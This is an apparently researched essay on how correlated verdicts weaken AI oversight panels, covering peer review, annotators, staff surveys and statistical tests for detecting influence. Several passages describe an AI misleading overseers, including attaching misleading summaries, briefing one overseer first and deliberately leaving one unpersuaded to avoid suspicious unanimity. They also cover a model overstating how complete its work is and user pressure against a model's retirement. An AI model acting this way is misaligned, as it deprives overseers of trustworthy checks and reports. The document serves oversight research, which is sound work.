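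Averaging also implies that everyone eventually agrees. Bhadra and Schweinberger describe a different linear model, in which each person keeps a permanent base opinion and adds a fraction of other people's opinions to it. Suppose Ana and Ben each shift by half as much as the other does, and the AI directly raises Ana's opinion by 10 points. Ben's then rises by 5, which raises Ana's by another 2.5. The increases keep shrinking, and they total about 13.3 points for Ana and 6.7 for Ben. Bhadra and Schweinberger use the model as an illustration and do not endorse it.

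Which model is more accurate depends on whether overseers keep returning to their own evidence. If they do, an AI's influence on their colleagues fades with distance, but it can accumulate if they mostly discuss one another's opinions.

### Reviewers who use AI

Academic conferences collect several scores for every paper, so they provide some of the best measurements of how sharing a tool affects evaluators. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) describes an earlier study of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which found that at least 15.8% of reviews were AI-assisted. These reviews gave scores about 0.14 points higher than human reviews of the same paper, and raised the paper's probability of acceptance by 3.1%.

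Comparing reviews of the same paper rules out the possibility that reviewers who used AI received better papers. Those reviewers may still have been more generous or busier than the others. The effect on a single paper is small, but it shifts scores in the same direction across a whole conference. AI use can also reach many panels without being very common. If each of a paper's four reviewers independently had a 15.8% chance of using AI, about half of all papers would have at least one AI-assisted review, and 12% would have two or more.

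Reviews written by AI differ more from human ones. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), a GPT reviewer gave an average score of 7.3 and a Claude reviewer gave 6.1, while humans gave 4.3. The AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. A paper may therefore get high scores from both AI reviewers because they share the same preferences.

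Human scores also predicted the conference's decisions better than AI scores did. Among 8,015 papers with both kinds of review, a randomly chosen accepted paper outscored a randomly chosen rejected one 82% of the time on human scores and 71% on AI scores. Part of that gap may exist because acceptance decisions are normally based on human reviewers' scores.

The same paper shows how to exploit a shared reviewer. For about $0.25 per paper, a program rewrote papers without improving their science and raised the scores that AI reviewers gave them. A tool that several reviewers consult is in Dev's position in the diagram. An author who can get high scores from the tool doesn't need to know who the reviewers are, and neither does an AI whose work they are judging.

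Some uses of AI seem to improve reviewing. At ICLR 2025, a system read submitted reviews and flagged vague or unprofessional comments. *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026) describes a randomised trial of the system that covered more than 20,000 reviews, 43% of which received suggestions. According to *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, 27% of reviewers updated their reviews, which became 80 words longer and were judged more informative. The system asked reviewers to explain their own opinions, which is less likely to make those opinions alike than giving them a draft review.

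The AAAI conference on artificial intelligence went further in 2026 and gave every main-track submission one clearly labelled AI review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), which surveys the rules on AI at 111 conferences and journals, calls this the first large-scale field deployment of AI-assisted peer review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey with 5,834 responses, in which people preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. The survey measured people's opinions of the reviews, and authors and reviewers may not notice an error they share with the AI.

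When an AI review is labelled, a committee can count it as one opinion, whereas three people who quietly consult the same model appear to give three separate opinions. But a labelled review can still influence all the human reviewers if they read it before writing their own.

### Annotators who ask a language model

Paid raters are strongly tempted to hand their work to a language model because they often earn money per item. It is hard to know how many do, since those who do have good reason to hide it. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), a survey of researchers who collect data from people, traces their trust in crowd workers to experiments in 2008, which found that the combined labels of non-experts could match those of experts.

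That result depends on the workers making different mistakes. If three annotators all paste the items into the same model, their majority vote is no more accurate than the model, but their perfect agreement makes the labels look excellent.

The usual screening would probably not catch workers who ask a language model for answers. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), an experiment on AI-assisted annotation, recruited workers with approval ratings of at least 95% and tested their understanding with examples on which earlier annotators had strongly agreed. Such questions weed out careless people, but a worker who asks a language model will probably get the easy examples right.

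Shared labels cause a further problem when developers use them to evaluate the model that helped to produce them. Suppose each item has two possible labels, a model picks the right one 80% of the time, and annotators working independently pick it 90% of the time. Measured against their labels, the model appears 74% accurate. If the annotators copy the model's label half the time, even without being persuaded that it is right, the model appears 87% accurate. The model has not changed, and the annotators' own accuracy has fallen to 85%.

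### When the people who use a model also judge it

Staff at AI developers use their company's models in their daily work and help judge how capable those models are. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI that could replace its researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. Automated tests once helped show that models were below this threshold, but recent models pass most of them, so the company has relied on its employees' judgment. In 2025 it asked seven researchers whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could completely automate the work of a junior colleague, and none of them thought so.

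Anthropic's conclusion for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, describes how Anthropic gathered the answers. The most important question was whether the model could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was close to zero.

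The wording may also have influenced people's answers. The survey's title named the safety level in question, and the label on the key table referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Five of the 16 still gave an answer higher than "unlikely". Anthropic sent those five direct messages and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of them never directly answered the question a second time, so METR objected to the statement that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

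METR had no reason to think that the messages put strong pressure on anyone, although it saw only summaries of them. But following up with only some people can bias a result even without pressure. Suppose one in five people had misread the question, whichever answer they gave. Checking with everyone would have moved about one person towards a lower answer and two towards a higher one. Checking only with the five could move people in only one direction.

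METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a field of research. It recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an option for chances below 1%. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review but did not, and it asked for no redactions.

In its next survey, Anthropic asked 18 people about Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the surrounding software. Anthropic held no follow-up conversations this time, though it suspected they would have lowered the numbers.

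Anthropic gave more weight to the qualitative judgment of its Responsible Scaling Officer, who had talked to employees and observed research in progress. In the averaging model, the officer would be at the centre, where Dev was. To illustrate the AI model's weaknesses, the company used Claude to find and summarise examples of the AI model's mistakes in internal reports, and people then checked the examples. Checking can remove bad examples, but it won't reveal a serious mistake that Claude left out.

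Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 again names daily use as the most significant factor in deciding that the model could not replace researchers. The company also used an internal test built from problems its engineers had solved, with an AI grading the answers. The card says one of the model's main weaknesses is that it exaggerates how complete its work is. Staff who relied on the model's own reports might therefore overrate it. That would be the safer mistake when they are judging its capabilities, but not when the reports describe the results of safety work.

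### Twelve times as productive

Staff estimates of how much Claude helps them have risen quickly. In 2025, the six researchers who gave a figure for Sonnet 4.5 put the gain at between 15% and about 100%. In the survey on Mythos Preview, respondents estimated that they produced, on average, about four times what they would have without AI. By October 2026, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, double the figure for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

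METR, which spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the 12-fold figure as very weak evidence, because it came from quick, informal Slack polls and because individual gains do not produce an equal gain for the company. Anthropic had made a similar point about the earlier fourfold figure, saying that researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If people could see earlier poll answers before responding, they could also have moved their own answers closer to those.

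An organisation's shared beliefs can lower its members' estimates of how much AI helps them, as well as raise them. When METR (2026) surveyed technical workers about how much AI increased the value of their work, its own staff gave the lowest answers of any group. METR suspects this is because its staff had in mind earlier findings that people overestimate these gains. The staff may be right, but they had all heard the same warning, so their answers may not have been independent of one another.

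Outsiders can seldom check any of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to avoid helping other developers speed up. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR found the company's public August risk report had understated the acceleration under way. That suggests the company's own assessments tended to be reassuring, even while its staff were giving very high estimates of their productivity.

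In November, Anthropic decided that it had met the threshold for AI research after all. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the company's stock market filing, which bases the decision on what Anthropic expects from future models. Mowshowitz argues that the current model had already met the threshold, since 32 of 100 versions of Anthropic's own calculation gave a speed-up of at least twofold, which counts as dramatic. The earlier staff surveys concerned weaker models, so the decision doesn't show that they gave the wrong answer.

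### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

People outside a company can also become attached to a model and affect what its developer does with it. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the standard model in ChatGPT. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that the backlash was severe enough for OpenAI to restore GPT-4o temporarily for paying users. On 29 January 2026, the company announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT, according to the notices listed in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026).

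Many of the users had practical reasons to object. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the campaign. Users described learning the model's quirks and building their work around it, and paying customers complained of losing control over their own tools. Companionship or other emotional attachment appeared in 402 posts (27%), and 93 posts expressed both attachment and dependence on the model for work. The posts came from people who chose to protest, so the figures can't show how common attachment was among all users.

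Shared experience and mutual influence probably both contributed to the reaction to losing GPT-4o. Millions of people had used the model and could have missed it independently, but they also read one another's posts. *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025) compared Japanese and English posts from the first 48 hours and found a large difference in how quickly users began to express loss, so the reaction depended on the community as well as the model.

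The campaign could have arisen without GPT-4o planning it. The model's replies could affect OpenAI's decision through users' attachment and protests, but this meets the path test only if the decision in turn affects what the model is trying to maximise. Training that rewards replies people like can make a model endearing without rewarding it for staying in service. Either way, the developer faces much the same pressure, because the people most affected by a model's manner push to keep it, and some of them would oppose its withdrawal whatever the reason.

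*Empathy Is Not What Changed* mentions a researcher who regards this kind of attachment as a safety concern for that reason. But companies normally listen to their customers, and these customers were describing a real loss. *The GPT-4o Shock* recommends announcing retirements clearly and briefly keeping the old and new models available together. That suits a model that is merely out of date, but if a developer found a dangerous fault in a popular model, it might have to switch the model off the same day, giving users no time to adjust.

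## How much agreement is worth when verdicts are not independent

When overseers copy a colleague, defer to a senior or ask the same AI tool, their verdicts provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. A panel's effective number of votes is the number of independent verdicts that would carry as much information as its correlated ones.

### Deriving the effective number of votes

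Suppose n overseers judge many items whose right answers are known. Each overseer scores 1 for every item she gets wrong and 0 for every item she gets right. The error correlation between two overseers is the ordinary correlation between their scores. It is 0 if one person's mistakes don't help predict the other's, and 1 if the two always err together. For example, two overseers who each miss 20% of flaws will both miss 4% of flaws if their error correlation is 0, but 12% if it is 0.5. The average error correlation over all pairs is r.

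The share of the panel that is wrong varies from item to item. If each overseer's score has variance v and the overseers err independently, that share has variance v/n, which shrinks as the panel grows. Correlation adds a covariance of rv for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs, so the variance becomes v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. A panel of m independent overseers would have variance v/m. The two are equal when

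m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

and this m is the effective number of votes. The formula comes from survey research, where Leslie Kish used it in the 1960s to work out how much a sample of similar people is worth.

Ten judges with an average error correlation (r) of 0.206 are worth 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206), or about 3.5 independent votes. A hundred such judges would be worth about 4.7. The number never exceeds 1/r, which here is about 4.9, however large the panel is.

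In the earlier example, Ben and Chloe each copied Ana half the time. Their errors therefore have a correlation of 0.5 with Ana's and 0.25 with each other's, so the three verdicts are worth about 1.6 independent votes.

### Panels of AI judges

The most detailed recent measurements come from panels of AI judges, which are language models that grade text or the output of other models, so the numbers don't carry over directly to people.

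Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and their most common answer counted as correct. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made the nine judges worth 2.18 independent votes. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. If the judges had erred independently, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. Two further sets of language questions gave 2.35 and 2.48 votes. Asking the models to reason step by step made matters slightly worse because their errors became more alike.

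The ten judges worth 3.5 independent votes are also a real panel. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) created them by giving five small open models two different prompts each for choosing the better of two replies. They also tested three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. These were much more accurate, averaging 92%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4 independent votes.

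Using judges from different companies may add little independence. In each of the three most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel, the two models came from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they have the same developer, but also when they are more accurate. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check labels for online shopping, found a clearer benefit from mixing model families, with a correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. Asking one model repeatedly adds the least independence. According to *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of an item by the same model are worth between one and two independent ratings.

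The largest of these panels had 32 models. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested it on three sets of language questions with a hundred human labels per item. By the formula, the 32 judges were worth 2.0 to 2.2 votes.

| Panel of AI judges | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective votes | Limit for a panel of any size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, small open models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
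| Hossain and colleagues, leading models | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Kohli, first set of questions | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Li and colleagues, three sets of questions | 32 | 0.43–0.49 | 2.0–2.2 | 2.0–2.3 |

Li and colleagues also compared their panel with simulated groups of people, made by drawing a few of the hundred human labels at random. The panel's 32 models estimated how all hundred people split about as well as 2.3 to 3.8 random labels would. When Li and colleagues instead matched the panel to human labels by how varied the errors were, it was equivalent to 4.2 to 6.5 labels. A panel can therefore make varied errors and still give a poor picture of what people think.

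### More votes, but not always a better majority

Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number of votes does not predict how often a majority will be right. When they combined six leading models with five small open ones, the mixture was worth 3.8 effective votes and its majority was right 91.5% of the time. The three leading models were worth only 1.4 effective votes, but their majority was right 93.3% of the time because their individual accuracy made up for their lack of independence.

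The average correlation also doesn't show which overseers share their errors. Suppose five overseers each miss 20% of flaws, and three of them always vote alike while the other two judge independently. The average correlation is 0.3, which would make the panel worth 2.3 independent votes. But the three always form a majority, so the panel misses 20% of flaws, the same share as one overseer would alone. If all five instead shared their errors evenly, for instance because each followed the same outside adviser 55% of the time, the average correlation would again be 0.3, but the majority would miss only about 15%.

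A panel worth only a few independent votes can still be useful. The 21 combinations in *SynthAVE* were worth only 2.6 votes, but together they did better than any one of them alone.

### What is known about panels of people

Researchers have measured human panels this way less often. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on the questions where nine AI judges were worth 2.2 to 2.5. That estimate is probably too high for people. Kohli drew the ten labels at random from the pooled answers, so it reflects mistakes that people share because an item is confusing, but not mistakes they share because they talked to each other. The most common human answer also served as the answer key, so it was always scored as correct.

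*Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) offers a more direct test. The researchers taught medical trainees to tell benign from malignant lung nodules, then had each one judge 30 scans with diagnoses confirmed by surgery or three years of follow-up. Trainees who worked without AI were right 67.8% of the time. When the researchers grouped these trainees into every possible panel of three, the majority was right 70.5% of the time, compared with 75.6% if their errors had been independent. Shared errors eliminated about two-thirds of the accuracy the panels would otherwise have gained from voting. The trainees never discussed the scans, so conformity did not cause the shared errors.

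An AI adviser made the trainees' errors less alike. Those who had its help while judging were right 75.5% of the time individually and 82.6% in simulated panels, only 2.3 points below what the panels would have scored if their members' errors were independent. This does not rule out the worry about annotators who all consult the same model, because this AI was right on 25 of the 30 scans and had no stake in the answers, and the trainees often overruled it when it was wrong. An adviser that misled them on chosen scans could have made their errors more alike.

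Panels of doctors seem to keep improving as they grow. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) found that pooled diagnoses became more accurate up to groups of nine. *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* (Wolf, Krause and colleagues, 2015) found that combining several radiologists' separate readings of a mammogram caught more cancers than a single radiologist did. In both studies, the doctors judged independently before anyone combined their answers.

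A different kind of judge may add more than another judge of the same kind. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, reanalysed six datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. People agreed with one another more than their accuracy alone would predict, and in five of the six datasets more than they agreed with a machine. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, found the same pattern in image labelling. They estimated a correlation of about 0.7 between two people and 0.4 between a person and a machine, but these figures are for underlying confidence in each label and can't be used as r in the formula.

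Language models may differ less from people than those image classifiers did. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that people's and language models' forecasting errors were positively correlated, and that prompting the models to think differently mostly didn't change this. But *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* reports that when a model left the right diagnosis off its list, an individual physician named it in 30% to 38% of cases.

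### The paradox of unanimity

The formula describes errors that overlap to some average degree. But a panel may almost always work well and occasionally fail all at once, for example because every member read the same misleading summary. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) showed that when such a hidden failure is possible, adding more agreeing verdicts to a unanimous set can make the conclusion less likely to be true.

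Suppose an AI's output is equally likely to be sound or flawed. Each of n overseers independently approves 90% of sound outputs and 20% of flawed ones, unless the whole panel is compromised and approves everything, which has a 1% chance of happening. All n overseers then approve a sound output with probability 0.99 × 0.9ⁿ + 0.01, and a flawed one with probability 0.99 × 0.2ⁿ + 0.01. The chance that a unanimously approved output is sound is the first probability divided by the sum of the two.

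| Overseers | Sound, if all approve | Panel compromised, if all approve | Sound, if all but one approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 1.8% | – |
| 5 | 98.3% | 3.3% | 98.1% |
| 10 | 97.3% | 5.5% | 99.999% |
| 20 | 92.9% | 14.2% | over 99.999% |

The first few approvals help because they rule out ordinary mistakes. Five uncompromised overseers would all approve a flawed output only about once in 3,000 times. Beyond that, nearly every flawed output that gets unanimous approval was approved by a compromised panel, which would approve it however many members it had. Uncompromised panels also approve sound outputs unanimously less often as they grow, from 59% of the time with five members to 12% with twenty. So when all twenty overseers approve, there is a serious possibility that the panel is compromised.

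In this example, a compromised panel never rejects anything, so a single rejection rules out compromise. Nineteen approvals and one rejection are therefore better evidence than twenty approvals. In practice, a compromised panel can still reject some things, and an AI that knew of this reasoning could deliberately leave one overseer unpersuaded.

Gunn and colleagues apply the same calculation to police line-ups. In the experiments they draw on, witnesses identified the real culprit 52% of the time and an innocent suspect about 13% of the time. Suppose the suspect is initially as likely to be guilty as innocent, and 1% of line-ups are so biased that witnesses choose the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. The probability of guilt then never reaches 95%, however many witnesses unanimously identify the suspect. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous identifications are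 weaker evidence of guilt than three.

The Sanhedrin, a court of ancient Jewish law with 23 judges for most capital cases, acquitted a defendant if all the judges condemned him. The reason given in the Talmud is that the court had to wait a day in the hope of finding new points for the defence. The calculation supports the rule under reasonable assumptions, although judges who talk to one another are not independent in the way it assumes.

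An AI that wants approval makes the problem worse, since it has no need to compromise the panel when its output is sound. Suppose it compromises the panel for 2% of flawed outputs and no sound ones, which is still 1% of all outputs. A unanimously approved output then has a 96.7% chance of being sound with five overseers, 94.6% with ten and 85.9% with twenty. As more overseers are added, the chance falls towards zero, because eventually only a compromised panel could be unanimous.

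An organisation worried about such failures therefore gains little by adding overseers who would fail together. In the original example, going from five overseers to ten doubles the work and makes unanimous approval slightly less convincing. The organisation gains more by adding someone with a different weakness. Kohli calculates that halving the correlation among the nine AI judges would make them worth 3.5 votes instead of 2.2, which no number of additional similar judges could do. Li and colleagues replaced one or two of the strongest models in small panels with models that were less accurate on their own, and the panels became both more accurate and more varied. Accuracy rose by at most 1.1 percentage points when they picked the replacements for variety, and by at most 2.7 when they picked them for the panel's accuracy. They chose the replacements on the same items they used for scoring,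 so the benefit on new items may be smaller.

### When unanimity is innocent

Some outputs are so plainly sound that everyone should approve them. If overseers approve 99% of sound outputs instead of 90%, twenty honest overseers will all approve about 82% of them, and an output with unanimous approval has a 98.8% chance of being sound. It would be unfair to accuse a panel of copying, or an AI of manipulation, because twenty people agreed that a spelling correction was harmless. The number of approvals is suspicious only if honest overseers would rarely agree that much on an item of that kind.

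Overseers' errors can also be correlated without any influence between people, because some flaws are harder to spot than others. Suppose nobody misses the easiest half of the flaws, and each overseer independently misses 40% of the rest. Each overseer then misses 20% of all flaws, and the correlation between any two overseers' errors is 0.25. By the formula, ten such overseers are worth only 3.1 independent votes.

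Kohli tried to separate difficulty from other causes by grouping items by how much human annotators disagreed, then shuffling each AI judge's errors among items in the same group. The average correlation between the judges' errors fell from 0.391 to 0.060, so difficulty measured this way explained only a small part of the correlation. Even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes. But items that are easy for people may be hard for models, so this method probably misses some of the difficulty that the models share.

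Kohli's panel was still more reliable when it was unanimous. The judges were right on 90.9% of the items they all agreed on and on 63.1% of the rest. But about one unanimous verdict in eleven was wrong, whereas nine independent judges would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer.

These figures come from ordinary test items that nobody had designed to fool the judges. An AI that learns what a panel tends to overlook can produce flaws of that kind, and on those outputs the verdicts may be worth little more than one vote, whatever r was on the test. A count of approvals alone can't distinguish such an output from an easy item, so the tests on real records also use who voted when and what each person had seen.

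## Detecting group manipulation from the record of verdicts

Organisations that review an AI's work usually record who judged each output, what they decided and when. Manipulation can leave traces in that record. For example, more overseers may miss the same flaw than would be likely if they judged independently, or verdicts may depend on who spoke first. Innocent causes can leave the same traces, so the record is better evidence that overseers' verdicts are connected than of why they are connected.

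### Flaws that everyone misses

The most direct check uses flaws that testers plant in outputs, so that they know the right verdict. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each miss 20% of 200 planted flaws. If they err independently, all three miss a given flaw with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, so about 1.6 flaws should be missed by all three. The record contains 12. Independent overseers would produce 12 or more only about once in ten million such tests.

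This many joint misses need not mean that the overseers copied one another or that the AI misled them all, because the calculation assumes that every flaw is equally hard to spot. Suppose instead that a tenth of the flaws are hard, and that each overseer misses 80% of those and 13.3% of the rest. Each still misses 20% overall. The chance that all three miss a flaw is now 0.1 × 0.8³ + 0.9 × 0.133³, or 5.3%, which gives an average of 10.7 joint misses in 200 flaws with no influence. Twelve or more would turn up in over a third of such tests.

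Copying would explain the 12 about as well. If all the flaws were equally hard and Ben and Chloe each copied Ana 43% of the time, the expected number would also be about 12.

Manipulation can produce the same figures as hard flaws. If the AI attaches a misleading summary to a tenth of the flawed outputs, and each overseer misses 80% of those flaws and 13.3% of the others, every combination of verdicts is exactly as likely as it was when a tenth of the flaws were simply hard to detect.

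Excess joint misses are common even when nobody is trying to mislead anyone. All nine AI judges that Kohli tested were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. About half of these shared mistakes came from seeing a contradiction where there was none. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors across two different kinds of AI judge. It lists possible causes, including overly literal reading, unstated conventions, shared training and a reluctance to give top marks, and concludes that its data cannot be used to distinguish between them.

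An organisation can make the check fairer by separately measuring how hard the planted flaws are to spot. It could first show them to outside reviewers who see neither the AI's summaries nor the panel's verdicts. If these reviewers also find a tenth of the flaws hard to spot, the right comparison for the 12 joint misses is 10.7, not 1.6.

### Verdicts that depend on who went first

Speaking order can help show whether reviewers miss the same flaws because one copies the other or because those flaws are hard. Suppose Ana and Ben each miss 20% of flaws when judging alone. If all flaws are equally hard and Ben copies Ana half the time when she goes first, but she never copies him, then 12% of flaws get past both of them when Ana goes first and 4% when Ben does. If they never influence each other but a tenth of the flaws are hard, 8% get past both in either order.

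This works only if the order is unrelated to the outputs. If Ana volunteers to go first on difficult outputs, joint misses will be more common when she does, even if Ben ignores her. For this reason, the ICML trial's organisers randomly chose which reviewer to ask to open each discussion.

### Changes in who agrees with whom

Suppose the correlation between Ana's errors and Chloe's rises from 0.1 to 0.5 after their team starts using a new AI. Chloe may have begun deferring to Ana, or the AI may have learned to brief Ana first. Or Ana and Chloe may have moved to the same project and started seeing the same kinds of flaw.

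Large organisations will find some changes like this by chance. Fifty overseers form 1,225 pairs, and a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 61 of them even if nothing had changed. A flagged pair therefore needs a second test on new items before anyone draws conclusions about the two people.

Comparing the same overseers on two AI systems rules out some innocent explanations. If their errors are much more alike on one system's outputs than on the other's, friendship or shared training can't easily explain the difference, because those influences are present with both systems.

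The systems' flaws may differ, though. In the first example, 20 of the 200 flaws are hard. If an improved version of the AI avoids two-thirds of the easy flaws and none of the hard ones, a quarter of the remaining flaws are hard, and the correlation between any two overseers' errors rises from 0.25 to 0.40. The error correlation on one system's outputs may therefore rise only because the system makes fewer obvious mistakes.

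### Rating overseers without an answer key

Most outputs have no answer key. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate raters' error rates without one. The paper deals with medical records, where several observers may note different answers and the patient's true response is unavailable.

The method alternates between estimating the right answers and scoring the overseers. In a typical version, the analyst takes the majority verdict on each output as a provisional answer and calculates how often each overseer departs from it, separately for flawed and sound outputs. The analyst then recalculates the chance that each output is flawed, giving more weight to overseers who seem more accurate, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

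Agreement between overseers contains information about their accuracy, as a simple case shows. Suppose each overseer's accuracy is the same on flawed outputs as on sound ones. Define an overseer's edge as 2 × accuracy − 1, which is 0 for someone who guesses by coin toss and 1 for someone who is always right. If two overseers err independently, then 2 × (the share of outputs on which they agree) − 1 equals the product of their edges.

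Suppose Ana is right 90% of the time, Ben 80% and Chloe 70%, so that their edges are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. Ana and Ben agree on 74% of outputs, Ana and Chloe on 66%, and Ben and Chloe on 62%. These rates give edge products of 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. An analyst who knows only the agreement rates can calculate 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, which is the square of Ana's edge. Her edge is therefore 0.8, and her accuracy is 90%.

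Edges of −0.8, −0.6 and −0.4 fit the same agreement rates, and would mean that the three raters are right only 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. Corrada-Emmanuel, Pantridge and colleagues (2020) prove in *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* that this ambiguity is general: for three independent raters, the counts of the eight possible vote patterns leave two solutions, one of which is true. Analysts normally choose the one in which raters do better than chance. That is reasonable for everyday work, but would be wrong for a batch of outputs on which an AI had misled most of the panel.

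The method also requires raters' errors to be independent of one another, conditional on the right answer, which *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) calls its key assumption. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) notes that the method treats each rater's behaviour as constant, and Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers*, note that it treats all items as equally difficult. An AI that sways different overseers on different outputs violates all three assumptions.

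The resulting errors can be serious. Suppose Chloe now copies Ben half the time, which raises her accuracy to 75%. She and Ben agree on 81% of outputs, and she and Ana agree on 70%. The same calculation puts Ben's accuracy at 93%, Chloe's at 86% and Ana's at 78%. Ana is the best judge of the three and the only one not involved in the copying, but her estimated accuracy is the lowest. An organisation that weighted votes by these estimates would give hers the least weight.

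### Testing for independence without an answer key

Testing the assumption of independence normally requires more observed quantities than unknowns, and three overseers provide only an equal number. The frequencies of the eight vote patterns add up to 1, so seven of them are free to vary, and the model has seven unknowns: the share of flawed outputs and two error rates for each overseer.

Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues found a partial way round this. In any real batch, the share of flawed outputs is a fraction, such as 37 out of 200. When raters' errors are correlated, solving the equations for independent raters almost always gives a number containing a square root, which can't be the true share. The test is very sensitive, but they acknowledge that its practical use is limited. Real raters' errors are nearly always somewhat correlated, and an organisation needs to know whether the correlation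 is large.

A fourth overseer provides a more useful check. Suppose Elias joins the panel and is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. The analyst can now estimate the overseers' accuracy separately from each group of three. Ana's estimated accuracy is 90% in both of her groups that include Elias, but 78% in the group with Ben and Chloe. These estimates conflict, so some of the overseers' errors must be correlated. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that if all four groups gave consistent estimates, the raters' errors would be uncorrelated.

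Finding that somebody's errors are related does not identify the people involved. Two explanations fit this panel's votes:

| Overseer | Accuracy if Ben and Chloe share errors | Accuracy if Ana and Elias share errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 78% |
| Ben | 80% | 93% |
| Chloe | 75% | 86% |
| Elias | 80% | 71% |

If half of all outputs are flawed, each of the 16 possible vote patterns has the same frequency under both explanations, so no investigator could tell them apart, however much data they had. An investigator who picked the wrong one would clear the pair who share errors and suspect the other pair.

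Medical researchers face the same problem when they compare diagnostic tests without a definitive diagnosis. In *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) simulated 504,000 data sets with four tests, where only the first two had related errors. A standard check flagged the correct pair 12% of the time and the unrelated third and fourth tests 65% of the time. The model tends to fit the pair that agrees most, usually by overestimating the accuracy of those two tests, and the misfit then appears in other pairs.

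More data did not solve the problem. When the number of patients rose from 500 to 5,000, the check flagged the correct pair 17% of the time, up from 7%, but it flagged the wrong pair 80% of the time, up from 47%. It was better at detecting that something was wrong somewhere, doing so in 59% of the smaller data sets and 87% of the larger ones. It reliably identified the correct pair in some cases where the unrelated tests were much more accurate than the related ones.

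Adding independent overseers can help. If a fifth joined the panel, clearing Ben and Chloe would require assuming that the other three all share errors, which is less plausible. Jaffe and colleagues turn this idea into a score. For every set of four raters, they check whether the covariances between pairs fit the pattern expected if the raters were independent, and a pair that repeatedly breaks the pattern gets a high score. They developed the method partly for a contest in which more than 100 programs searched for irregularities in DNA. On those data, it found much the same groups of related programs as an analysis that used the true answers. The method works best when the raters fall into many separate groups, so it would be less useful on a small committee or where one AI had influenced most of the members.

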